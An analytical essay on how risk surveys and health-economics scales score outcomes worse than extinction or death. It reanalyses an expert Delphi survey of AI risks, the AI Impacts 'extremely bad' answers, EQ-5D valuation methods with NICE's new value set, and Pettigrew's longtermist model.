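Scoring level 5 as 10 raises the mean for dangerous capabilities from 3.49 to 3.49 + 5 × 0.215 = 4.57. The table applies the same formula to the five risks with the highest published means. The last two columns are calculated from rounded figures and are not results of the study.

| Risk | Published mean | Chance of level 5 | Mean if level 5 scores 10 | Mean if level 5 scores 100 |
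|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 4.57 | 23.9 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 4.32 | 19.3 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 4.54 | 23.4 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 4.37 | 20.6 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 4.08 | 15.6 |

The three-way tie at the top disappears, and competitive dynamics drops to fourth place, behind power centralization (the concentration of power and resources among those who control powerful AI). Power centralization has a published mean 0.02 lower than competitive dynamics, but its chance of catastrophe is 1.4 percentage points higher. If s is the score for level 5, power centralization moves ahead when (s − 5) × 0.014 exceeds 0.02, which means s is above about 6.4. Because the published figures are rounded, the true crossing point could be anywhere from about 5.7 to 7.3.

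A score of 6.4 is not extreme. At the logarithmic midpoint of each range, a level 4 financial loss is around $1 billion and a level 5 loss is around $1 trillion. Scoring the levels in proportion to these losses would make level 5 a thousand times as bad as level 4. The ranking would then follow the chance of catastrophe almost exactly, as it already does in the last column.

Risks outside the published top five could also move up if level 5 had a higher score. One example is AI misalignment, in which AI systems act against human goals or values. Pragmatic mitigations lowered its chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points to 9%, so it started at about 17%, above the 12.8% for false information. Its mean was too low for the top five, but a high enough score for level 5 would put it ahead of false information. If their published means were 0.2 apart, for example, a score of about 10 would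 be enough.

These results are not evidence that power centralization is a greater danger than competitive dynamics. The 95% interval for the chance of catastrophe is 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization and 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics. Different but overlapping groups of experts rated the two risks. The order of risks in the middle of the list depends on a scoring choice that the data can't settle and on differences that could easily be noise.

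Rescoring also changes the mitigations' apparent benefit. Across all 24 risks, they lowered the mean by 0.36 to 0.53. For dangerous capabilities, they lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points, so scoring level 5 as 10 instead of 5 would add another 0.5 to the reduction, roughly doubling the apparent benefit. For a risk whose chance of catastrophe barely moved, the apparent benefit would stay almost the same.

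### Everything past the threshold

Raising the score for level 5 makes every catastrophe count as worse, but extinction and outcomes worse than extinction still get the same score. If Risk A (a 2% chance of extinction) and Risk B (a 0.1% chance of something worse) each do negligible harm when their catastrophe doesn't happen, their mean scores are 1 + 4 × 0.02 = 1.08 and 1 + 4 × 0.001 = 1.004. Risk A ranks higher no matter how much worse than extinction Risk B's outcome is, and changing the score for level 5 to 10 or 10,000 can't reverse the order.

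The low threshold also causes problems for outcomes less severe than extinction. A 3% chance of an accident that kills two million people has a higher mean severity (1.12) than Risk A, even though its expected death toll is 60,000 and Risk A's is about 160 million.

The instructions widen the category further because, according to MIT FutureTech, experts were to rate an outcome involving several kinds of harm at the highest level that any of them reached. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic, as would a permanent world dictatorship that tortured its subjects. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is therefore the chance of crossing at least one of ten thresholds, not the chance of a million deaths, and some thresholds may be much easier to cross than others.

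For a planner who believes some outcomes are worse than extinction, the mix of outcomes within level 5 matters. Take an invented risk for which, out of every 1,000 catastrophes at level 5, 989 kill about a million people each, 10 cause extinction and one is worse than extinction. Let the loss from one extinction be 1. Even if only deaths count, the 989 smaller catastrophes add up to a loss of about 0.12. The ten extinctions add 10, and the single worse outcome adds 1 + m, where m is its depth. At a depth of 9, the worse outcome adds as much loss as all ten extinctions. At a depth of 99, it accounts for about nine-tenths of the total loss.

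A second risk could get the same points at every level from every expert, yet never lead to anything worse than a million deaths. Its expected loss would be a tiny fraction of the first one's. To reflect the difference, an analyst would have to score level 5 separately for each risk. That would require knowing the mixture, which the survey didn't ask about.

Some indirect evidence about the mixture of outcomes at level 5 comes from forecasting tournaments, which Saeri and colleagues compare with their own results. One tournament set its threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths. The tournament estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, far below the Delphi figures. The different threshold explains only part of the gap, since specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Still, we would expect such a gap if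 most of the probability at level 5 belonged to events much smaller than extinction. The few larger events could still account for most of the expected loss.

### Harms the rubric cannot place

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the rubric, including that the descriptions at a given level may not be equally severe across the ten kinds of harm. Their example is authoritarian lock-in, which shares level 5 with a million deaths but might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

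If they are right, the published order of the top risks is even less certain than the rescoring suggests. The worst outcomes of power centralization are plausibly political, so its catastrophes might deserve a higher score than those of other risks. Raising that score from 5 to about 5.1 for power centralization alone would tie it with competitive dynamics.

Some experts may also have thought mainly about money, because financial losses are easy to quantify, and others about deaths. Saeri and colleagues add that people may find it easier to imagine a catastrophic attack than a catastrophe that builds through gradual social and economic change. That could raise the ratings of security risks relative to slower ones.

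None of the ten kinds of harm covers harm to AI systems or animals, which is a more serious omission for anyone concerned about suffering. One of the 24 risks was "AI welfare and rights", which concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate it using the column for human and civil rights, adjusted for AI systems where appropriate, but many found this hard. Several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question, not how important they thought the risk was. The researchers put the AI welfare results in the supplement instead of the main figures and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a sign that the experts thought the risk unimportant. They also say that the study probably undercounts risks to animals.

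Many of the outcomes that people consider worse than extinction involve digital minds, such as the digital slavery that Grey and Segerie describe. An expert who feared a future with trillions of suffering digital minds could not have expressed that fear clearly on this scale, which would have needed an eleventh column for such minds as well as a sixth level above catastrophic.

Experts estimated how likely each level of harm was over the next five years, so their answers also leave out how bad life would be after that. A regime that took permanent control of the world in 2029 would count as authoritarian lock-in, at level 5, whether its subjects went on to live in tolerable boredom or in agony. Yet most of the value at stake lies in the centuries after 2030.

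### The case for five levels and five years

Saeri and colleagues wanted to help governments and companies decide which AI risks to deal with first, who was most exposed and who should act. Their scale had to cover fraud, discrimination, job losses and bioweapons, and a scale built around extinction would have grouped most of these together at the bottom. With five levels and ten columns, a privacy specialist and a weapons specialist could at least answer the same question.

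Saeri and colleagues chose these limits deliberately. They worried that a three-year horizon would tie the experts too closely to what AI could already do. A horizon of 10 to 15 years would have added much uncertainty without clearly making the answers more useful. They tested the survey on six experts who talked through their reasoning as they answered. The testers thought the original $10 billion threshold for catastrophic financial loss was too low, and some AI-related risks already do more damage than that each year. Raising the threshold to $100 billion left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level, but Saeri and colleagues judged that a sixth level would make the task harder without making the answers much more precise.

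The same reply applies to adding a level for outcomes worse than extinction, and it may be stronger there. If experts answer in whole percentage points, the smallest probability they can give above zero is 1%, ten times the probability of Risk B. Allowing fractions of a point wouldn't make their guesses reliable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked the question, and were much lower when it included examples of unlikely events. An error of that size in one probability could change a break-even depth from 20 to 20 million.

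For some decisions, the top of the scale doesn't matter much. The experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, and at least a 5% chance from all 24 even with pragmatic mitigations. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance as intolerable. A regulator who accepts the estimates has enough reason to require safeguards, whether or not a few of the catastrophes would be worse than extinction. As with maxipok, grouping the worst outcomes together does more harm when someone has to choose which risk to act on first, a choice the study is meant to inform.

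### The "extremely bad" answer in the AI Impacts surveys

The other well-known surveys of AI experts concern a much more distant future, but their worst answer option also has no lower limit. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It asks them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity.

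*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results of the 2016 edition, which had five answers: "extremely good", "on balance good", "neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median researcher gave "extremely bad" a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues used the same example in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance.

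The "e.g." makes extinction only one example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so the category can also include outcomes less or more severe than extinction. Respondents could include a war that killed a billion people, since the survey doesn't specify how bad "extremely bad" has to be, or a future of endless torture, for which the survey has no other answer.

To find out what respondents meant by "extremely bad", Grace and colleagues asked each of them one of three more direct questions. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5% (mean 16.2%). A version about humans being unable to control advanced AI had a median of 10% (mean 19.4%), and a version limited to the next 100 years had a median of 5% (mean 14.4%). Because these medians are close to the median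 for "extremely bad", Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the probability respondents gave to that category was for extinction or similar disempowerment, rather than less severe outcomes.

This inference is reasonable for the mild end of the category, but it doesn't cover the severe end. A researcher who expected a miserable permanent dictatorship would probably have counted it as disempowerment, so the direct questions don't separate out outcomes worse than extinction either.

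Subtraction can't isolate the worse outcomes either. In principle, subtracting the probability of extinction from the probability of "extremely bad" should leave the probability of everything else in that category. With the 2023 means, however, 9% − 16.2% gives a negative number. This may be partly because the direct question also covers AI short of high-level machine intelligence, or because some respondents don't consider every kind of disempowerment extremely bad. But Grace and colleagues also found that wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. A seven-point discrepancy would hide any plausible probability of a worse-than-extinction outcome.

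Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the direct question about future AI advances rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. If researchers had become less worried about extinction, both should have fallen.

AI Impacts ran the latest edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports its results for the direct questions in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On the question about future AI advances, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean rose to 18.3%. Across the three versions combined, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% at least a 25% chance. Only about 10% of invited researchers replied, and those at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Portfolio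 also warns against reading the figures as the probability of extinction, because they include lasting disempowerment.

The probability that a consistent respondent gives to "extremely bad" is an upper limit on the probability they assign to outcomes worse than extinction *for humanity*. The limit doesn't cover the suffering of animals or digital minds, since the question is about humanity. It is also very loose. Suppose a researcher gives a 90% chance to "extremely good" and 10% to "extremely bad". If extremely good futures are worth 1 and the bad outcomes are all extinction, worth 0, the expected value of the future is 0.9. If one in ten of the bad outcomes is instead worth −100, the expected value is 0.9 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.1, which is worse than certain extinction. Both sets of beliefs produce the same survey answers, and both count as optimistic by the measure that Grace and colleagues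 use, which is whether good outcomes are more likely than bad ones.

A follow-up question could help to separate extinction from worse outcomes. After an expert gives 10% to the worst answer, the survey could ask how much of that 10% belongs to extinction and how much to outcomes the expert considers worse. An expert who assigned one part in a hundred to the worse outcomes would be giving them a probability of 0.1%, without having to estimate such a small number directly. The same question would work for level 5 of the Delphi rubric, and Saeri and colleagues already propose a separate Delphi study to improve its descriptions of harm. The answers would still depend on the wording, and they would give only probabilities. To compare the worse outcomes with extinction, the survey would also have to ask how much worse they are and record the answers without truncation, which would replace every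 answer beyond some limit with the limit itself.

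## Health scales that give negative values to states worse than death

Health economists have asked members of the public for decades how much worse than death an outcome can be, and public bodies use the answers to decide which treatments to pay for. Their most widely used tool is the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version has three levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems, which makes 243 possible health states. A newer version has five levels and 3,125 states. Researchers ask a sample of the public to value some of the states and estimate the rest with a statistical model. The resulting value set assigns 1 to full health, 0 to being dead, and negative values to states that the public considers worse than being dead.

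Multiplying a state's value by the time spent in it gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Ten years at 0.6 are worth 6 QALYs, and a year at −0.5 subtracts half a QALY. Restoring someone from −0.5 to full health therefore gains 1.5 QALYs from a single year.

Early health indices treated death as the worst possible outcome, much as many catastrophe scales treat extinction. Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020), in *Drop Dead*, describe an influential 1970 index that measured how well people could carry out daily activities. It defined death as a total loss of function, so no state could rank below it. In 1972, another group of researchers set death at 0 "for convenience" and allowed negative values for any states that might be worse than death.

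### Trading years of life

The usual way to value a health state is the time trade-off. A respondent compares ten years in the state with a shorter life in full health, and the interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the two seem equally good. Someone who considers six healthy years as good as ten years with chronic back pain gives the back pain a value of 6/10, or 0.6.

This procedure can't produce a negative number, because the shortest possible healthy life is zero years. A British survey in the early 1990s, the Measurement and Valuation of Health study, therefore used a different task for people who said they would rather die immediately than spend ten years in a state. They compared immediate death with a life of 10 − x years in the state followed by x years in full health. The worse the state, the more healthy years they needed as compensation. If U is the value of a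 year in the state, the two options are equally good when

(10 − x)U + x = 0, so U = −x / (10 − x).

A respondent who needs four healthy years to make up for six bad ones values the state at −4/6, or about −0.67. This uses the formula for depth in the gamble between a good future and a terrible outcome, m = q / (1 − q), with the healthy share of the ten years in place of the probability q.

The interviewers let people trade in steps of three months, so the most extreme answer possible was that it took 9.75 healthy years to make up for three bad months. That answer gives a value of −9.75/0.25 = −39. Devlin, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2009), in *A uniform Time Trade Off method for states better and worse than dead*, point out that the lowest value depends on the size of the steps. It would have been −9 with steps of a year and −119 with steps of a month.

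The formula also magnifies small differences at the bottom of the scale. An answer of 9.5 years gives −19 and an answer of 9.75 years gives −39, so a difference of three months out of ten years lowers the value by 20. Near the other end, raising the answer from three months to six lowers the value only from about −0.03 to −0.05.

Devlin and colleagues tested a replacement that uses one formula for all states. Both lives begin with extra years in full health, called lead time. Life B has L healthy years followed by t years in the state, while Life A has x healthy years and then death. When the two are equally good, x = L + tU, so U = (x − L) / t. If a respondent would give up some of the lead time to avoid the state, x is less than L and U is negative. The respondent has then rated the state as worse than being dead, without an interviewer having to describe it that way.

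A respondent can give up at most the whole lead time, L, so the lowest possible value for a state lasting time t is −L/t. If the lead time is as long as the time in the state, the lowest value is −1. Five years of lead time before one year in the state would allow values down to −5.

Devlin and colleagues ran a trial with 109 people in South Yorkshire, using 15 healthy years of lead time followed by ten in the state, so the lowest possible value was −1.5. Sixteen people gave up all 15 healthy years to avoid the worst state, which has extreme problems on all five dimensions. The interviewers then asked them to choose between immediate death and 20 healthy years followed by five in that state. The researchers recorded a value of −4 for anyone who still preferred death, although the true value could have been lower.

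According to *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, pure lead time caused serious framing effects, and respondents found the task difficult and gave inconsistent answers. Researchers now generally use a composite method, which applies the conventional trade-off to states better than dead and lead time to the rest. Its values run from 1 to −1, and an answer of −1 may mean exactly −1 or anything worse. In *Valuation of the EQ-5D-3L in Russia*, 600 of the 3,000 answers were negative, and 211 of those were −1.

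The lowest possible value therefore depends on the length of the imaginary life used in the interview, whereas the floors that some theories of value imply come from a view about how bad a state can be. Devlin and colleagues see no theoretical reason for a limit at −1 and give torture as an example of brief suffering that could be worse than that. On their interpretation, living to 50 in full health is exactly as good as living to 53 in full health and then spending a final year at −3.

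### Squeezing −39 into −1

Researchers who used the older method had a practical reason to dislike values such as −39. The scale has an upper limit of 1 but no comparable lower limit, so people with very negative views influence the average far more than anyone else. If nine people value a state at 0.5 and one values it at −39, the average is −3.45, and the state counts as far worse than death even though nine of the ten think it is well worth living in. Raising the one negative answer to −1 moves the average to 0.35.

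Researchers have used three methods to raise the lowest negative values to about −1 without changing positive values. Truncation records everything below −1 as −1. The British study replaced each negative value U with U / (1 − U), and the American study divided each negative value by 39.

| Raw value | Truncation | UK: U / (1 − U) | US: U / 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.2 | −0.006 |
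| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.026 |
| −9 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.231 |
| −39 | −1 | −0.975 | −1 |

Truncation leaves negative values down to −1 unchanged and erases all differences below that. The UK formula keeps the order of the values but shrinks the gaps between them more the lower they are. Substituting −x / (10 − x) for U gives −x/10, the negative of the healthy share of the ten years. The lowest possible value is −0.975, as Bansback, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2012) note in *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, because respondents could not answer more than 9.75 years. The US method keeps the ratios between negative values but moves most of them so close to 0 that a state at −1 becomes almost as good as being dead.

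These adjustments are large enough to change which states count as worse than dead. Of the 42 states that the British respondents valued directly, 32 had a negative average before the transformation. In the final value set, only about a third of all 243 states had negative values.

Lamers (2007), in *The transformation of utilities for health states worse than death*, applied all three approaches to answers from 298 Dutch respondents, who each valued 17 states. She fitted the usual statistical models and measured how far their predictions were from the observed values. Truncation gave the largest average error and the linear method (division by a constant) the smallest. This result is weak evidence for the linear method, because shrinking the negative values also shrinks the errors in predicting them. Lamers calls the choice of method arbitrary and suggests that researchers consider using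 medians, which a few extreme answers can't pull down.

In the Canadian survey, the choice between mean and median can greatly change how a health state is judged. One state with extreme anxiety or depression and moderate problems with mobility, self-care aside, had a mean value of 0.045 and a median of 0.3, even after the UK formula had made the negative answers less extreme. The state is barely better than being dead by the mean but clearly worth living in by the median.

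The choice of transformation has even distorted comparisons between countries. British values were lower than American ones for most states, but most of this apparent difference in attitudes came from the transformations that analysts applied after the interviews. Later researchers combined each country's answers with both transformations and both statistical models, producing eight value sets, and calculated the average gain in health from moving between states. Changing the transformation affected that average gain 3.2 times as much as switching between the British and American answers. The gain was 0.09 higher in the British value set than in the American one, and using the British transformation on the American data cut the difference to 0.02.

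### The same adjustments applied to catastrophes

Let the outcome of Risk B, which has a probability of 0.1%, be worth −39. Risk C is a new risk with a 1% chance of an outcome worth −1. As before, extinction is worth 0, the good future is worth 1, and Risk A is a 2% chance of extinction. The raw expected losses are

- Risk B: 0.001 × (1 + 39) = 0.04
- Risk C: 0.01 × (1 + 1) = 0.02

Risk B is twice as great. Suppose an analyst, worried by the size of −39, borrows one of the methods from health economics.

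| Method | Value of B's outcome | Value of C's outcome | Expected loss, B | Expected loss, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values | −39 | −1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Truncation | −1 | −1 | 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 | 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 |
| UK formula | −0.975 | −0.5 | 0.001 × 1.975 ≈ 0.002 | 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015 |
| US division | −1 | −0.026 | 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 | 0.01 × 1.026 ≈ 0.0103 |

All three methods reverse the order of Risks B and C. Risk C's expected loss becomes about ten times Risk B's under truncation, nearly eight times under the UK formula and about five times under the US method. Risk A's expected loss stays at 0.02, so it goes from half of Risk B's to ten times as large. Risks A and C tie on the raw values and under truncation, but Risk A ranks higher under the other two methods.

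Truncation reverses the ranking because it treats the two outcomes as equally bad and Risk C is ten times as likely. The reversal under the US method is more surprising, because dividing by 39 keeps B's outcome 39 times as far below extinction as C's. Dividing by a positive constant is only guaranteed to preserve rankings if the analyst divides every value by it, and the US method divides only the values below extinction. Dividing the good future by 39 as well would give losses of about 0.00103 for Risk B and 0.00051 for Risk C, which is still two to one. Because the US method leaves the good future at full size, its loss largely determines the ranking, and Risk C is ten times as likely to cause that loss.

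Compressing only the values below zero distorts comparisons between treatments. A year of treatment that moves a patient from −0.2 to 0 counts exactly as much as one that moves a patient from 0 to 0.2, although only the −0.2 has been transformed. Devlin and colleagues object to this in health care, where it can misdirect some money. A planner comparing catastrophes would face a larger version of the same problem, because most of the disagreement about Risk B concerns the compressed part of the scale.

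The raw values aren't reliable either. If a panel gave Risk B's outcome the lowest value that a time trade-off allowed, the ranking would depend on the size of the time steps. With one-year steps, the outcome would have a value of −9, and the expected loss of 0.01 would be half of Risk C's. With one-month steps, the value would be −119, and the expected loss of 0.12 would be six times Risk C's. Whoever designed the wooden board used in the interviews could therefore determine the ranking without realizing it.

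The problem of averages also arises when advisers score catastrophes. Suppose nine advisers put Risk B's outcome at −1 and a tenth puts it at −1,000. The median depth is 1, but the mean is 100.9, well past the break-even value of 19, so under the mean the tenth adviser alone decides whether Risk B outranks Risk A. Fairness between advisers is a decent reason to limit one person's influence, and a median or a vote would do that. But it isn't a reason to think the outcome can't be as bad as the tenth adviser believes. An analyst who truncates every answer at −1 confuses how much influence one adviser should have with how bad the outcome can be, and would still use −1 if all ten advisers said −1,000.

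### Do the negative answers measure anything?

All this assumes that the difference between raw values of −39 and −1 is meaningful. Gandhi, Rand and Luo tested a version of this assumption in *Valuation of Health States Considered to Be Worse Than Death* (2019), using composite time trade-off data from Singapore, the Netherlands, China, Thailand and Canada. If people can judge how much worse than death a state is, more severe states should get lower negative values.

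Negative values showed almost no sign of falling as health states became more severe. About a third of the answers from 1,000 people in Singapore were negative. As severity increased, the average positive answer fell from 0.89 to 0.21, as expected, but the average negative answer rose slightly instead of falling, from −0.98 to −0.89. The correlation between value and severity was −0.614 for positive answers and −0.016 for negative ones, and the other four countries gave similar results. People seemed able to say that a state was worse than death, but not how much worse.

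Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022), in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation in negative composite time trade-off values*, argue that the flat average is a statistical artifact. People differ in how severe a state has to be before they consider it worse than death. As severity rises, more people cross that threshold, and those who have just crossed it give values only slightly below 0, which pulls the average of the negative values back up. Suppose one person values a moderately severe state at −0.3 and a very severe one at −0.5, while another values them at 0.2 and −0.1. Both think the second state is worse, but the average of the negative values is −0.3 for both states, because the second person's answer is only counted for the second state.

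To avoid this problem, they analysed each of the 983 Dutch respondents separately, using the ten answers each had given. For most people, values fell as severity rose, and the average slope was steeper for negative answers (−0.041 per point of severity) than for positive ones (−0.028). They conclude that negative values do respond to severity.

This reply shows that the flat average can't be taken at face value, but it leaves some doubt about the negative answers. The model used to estimate the two slopes starts both of a person's lines at the same point at zero severity. Someone who gave 0.5 to every milder state and −1 to every severe one would therefore get a steep slope for the severe states without having distinguished between them. The floor of −1 makes such patterns likely, because a person who has already given −1 to one state can't give a worse state a lower value. Roudijk and colleagues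 found a floor effect among the few people who rated most of their states as worse than death. They accept that the limit of −1 depends on an arbitrary amount of lead time and that it is unclear what negative values represent.

Devlin and colleagues suspect that people who use up all their lead time are sometimes just signalling that a state is very bad, rather than giving a quantity. Their respondents also gave different answers to different tasks. When ranking the states on cards, they put "dead" last on average, below even the worst health state, yet many later traded away healthy years to avoid that health state. They may have thought of the ranking as a sequence in which people get sicker and then die.

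Researchers sometimes treat negative answers as a warning sign about the respondent. In the Canadian survey, 2,033 people each valued five health states, and about a quarter of them rated at least four as worse than dead. Bansback and colleagues excluded these people from the main analysis, along with others whose answers looked careless or illogical. Many of them had probably misunderstood the task, but a rule like this also removes anyone who sincerely holds such views. A survey about worse-than-extinction outcomes that used this rule would exclude the people whose answers are most relevant.

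If the negative numbers carry so little information, one option is to ignore their size. Yang, Rand and Luo tried this on the same five countries' data in *Censoring Time Trade-off Values at 0 Versus at −1*. They used a Tobit model, which treats an answer at a limit as meaning "this low or lower" and estimates the underlying values from the overall pattern of answers. They compared the limit of −1 used in current practice with a limit of 0, which treats every answer of 0 or below as meaning only that the state is no better than being dead.

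Setting the limit at 0 improved the model's fit to the data and reduced the number of illogical results, such as a worse state receiving a higher value. It also raised the values and narrowed their range. After rescaling, the two sets of values agreed almost perfectly, although the order of importance changed for some of the five dimensions. This suggests that the size of the negative answers adds little to what the other answers show about mobility, pain and the other dimensions.

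The method is less reassuring for a catastrophe planner. The model can estimate values below 0 because it has thousands of answers above 0 about the same five dimensions, and severe pain is plausibly like moderate pain, only stronger. Nobody has a comparable set of answers about mildly bad futures for estimating the value of a galaxy full of torture. Rescaling also moves the states relative to being dead, which matters little for comparing two painkillers but determines whether Risk A or Risk B ranks first. The useful part of the method is the "or lower". When an expert gives the worst available answer, an analyst should record that value as an upper limit instead of an exact value.

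### Britain's new value set

These technical choices affect budgets. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on new medicines, and compares a medicine's extra cost with the extra QALYs it provides. Until this year it relied on the British values from the 1990s, even when patients had filled in the newer five-level questionnaire.

NICE had already declined to adopt one replacement value set for England, proposed in *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018). Only 5.1% of states in that set were worse than dead, and the worst scored −0.285, compared with −0.594 in the old set. Independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and modelling, and NICE asked for a new study.

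For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults in 2023, mostly by video. Each participant valued ten states with the composite method and could flag answers they would reconsider, which the researchers dropped before fitting a Tobit model. The worst state had an estimated value of −0.567, close to the old figure. Within eight years, the estimate had risen halfway to the value of death and then fallen almost to where it started. Public feeling about extreme illness is unlikely to have changed that much and then changed back, so the methods probably explain much of the movement.

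NICE consulted on the new values in April. On 27 August 2026 it confirmed that it would adopt them in its medicine appraisals and guidelines, as Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association.

The value of the worst state barely changed, but the switch to EQ-5D-5L makes a large difference to which treatments look worthwhile. In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) recalculated 39 past decisions. In the 17 that concerned cancer drugs, which mostly extend life, the QALYs gained rose by an average of 12.5% and the cost per QALY fell by 11.1%. In 11 decisions about non-cancer treatments that improved quality of life without extending life, the QALYs gained fell by 37.5% and the cost per QALY rose by 61.4%. The remaining 11 concerned non-cancer treatments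 that extended life, and the QALYs gained rose in seven of them.

The reason is that most states of ill health now have higher values. Suppose a chronic illness moves from 0.2 to 0.4. Keeping a patient with the illness alive for ten more years is now worth 4 QALYs instead of 2, while curing the illness for ten years is worth 6 instead of 8. Similarly, if a bleak future moved from 0.2 to 0.4 on a catastrophe scale, saving the people in it from extinction would gain twice as much, while turning it into a good future would gain a quarter less.

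How researchers handled states worse than dead is only one of several factors behind this difference, and the comparison can't isolate its effect. Both value sets cover nearly the same range, and the main change is in between, where the average across all possible states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. This is partly because the old set took an extra 0.269 off any state with an extreme problem on any dimension, which applied to 211 of the 243 states. Biz and colleagues also had to convert old answers into new ones, so their results reflect how people describe their health when they have five levels to choose from instead of three. The samples, interview methods and statistical models differ as well, and attitudes may really have changed since the 1990s.

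NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) defends the change as better reflecting what people in the UK care about today. It cautions that the group with the largest losses contained only 11 estimates, and that many treatments in that group offered such small gains that a modest price cut could make them good value again. It also acknowledges that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out. Lamb reports that the industry's check of 71 appraisals found effects in the same directions, and that some patients could lose access to medicines.

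### Where the comparison with health breaks down

A value of −0.5 on the EQ-5D describes the quality of each year, whereas the value of a catastrophe's outcome covers everything that follows. Converting the first into the second would require multiplying by the number of years and people, and deciding whether misery adds up in that way. A future at −0.1 per person per year could be far worse in total than one at −0.9 if it lasted longer or contained more people. The −39 for Risk B therefore measures something different from the −39 in the time trade-off, even though the same arithmetic applies to both.

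One person's death is also a much smaller loss than extinction. Both lives in a time trade-off end in death, so respondents choose only when they die and how they live until then. When they prefer immediate death to ten years of agony, they can assume that their children will grow up and the world will carry on. Extinction ends all of that and prevents every later generation. A person might choose death over a year in the worst state of health and still think that humanity should endure a terrible century for the sake of what could follow.

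Health scales also depend on whose preferences are counted. Respondents imagine their own illness, and their answers reflect much besides health. Sampson and colleagues cite evidence that attitudes to euthanasia explain some of the differences, and religious belief may lead some respondents to refuse any trade with death. These are fair grounds for a decision about one's own life, but weaker grounds for judging whether a miserable civilisation of trillions would be better off not existing, because its inhabitants can't be surveyed. NICE has good reason to use the public's values, because the public funds and uses the health service. It is much harder to decide whose average should determine how negative Risk B's value is.

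Sampson and colleagues would go further and drop "dead" from the interviews. They argue that being dead isn't a state of health, that a dead person accumulates no QALYs on any scale, and that health economists need only the differences between states. They suggest other anchors, such as the worst state of health imaginable. Their proposal is at least arguable in health care, since many treatments move patients from one living state to another and never involve a comparison with death.

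A planner could follow that suggestion by setting the worst possible future at 0 and the good future at 1 without changing any ranking. But Risk A is a risk of extinction, so the planner would still have to assign extinction a value between 0 and 1. If the worst possible future has a depth of 39, that value is 39/40, or 0.975, and people who disagree about the depth will also disagree about the value.

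## Pettigrew's model of a small chance of a miserable long future

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2022) argues that a longtermist with a moderate dislike of risk may have to rank extinction above survival. Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives in it. Two people can agree on the value and probability of every outcome and still choose differently because one is less willing to take risks. In Pettigrew's model, this difference decides whether preventing human extinction is a good use of money.

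Pettigrew does not advocate extinction. He hopes readers will neither redirect their donations nor abandon effective altruism because of the paper, and he remains "agnostic" on what to conclude from it. In the version published in *The Monist* in 2024, he presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism.

### Four futures and three uses for the money

The model has four possible futures. These are their values, and their probabilities if nobody intervenes:

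| Future | What happens | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10 billion people at a time for a billion years, nearly all with extraordinarily good lives | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | A long but mediocre future, or a shorter happy one | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | As many people for as long, nearly all in unremitting pain | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

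One unit is a year of human life at the happiest level, and zero is non-existence. Extinction scores about 10^4 because people live through the century before it, but this is negligible beside the long futures' scores, which are around 10^19 in size. The miserable future has a depth of almost exactly 1 because Pettigrew assumes that pain can be as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. He treats the happy future as a hundred times as likely as the miserable one because longtermists expect human well-being to keep rising as it has historically.

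A donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall to compensate, in proportion to their original values.

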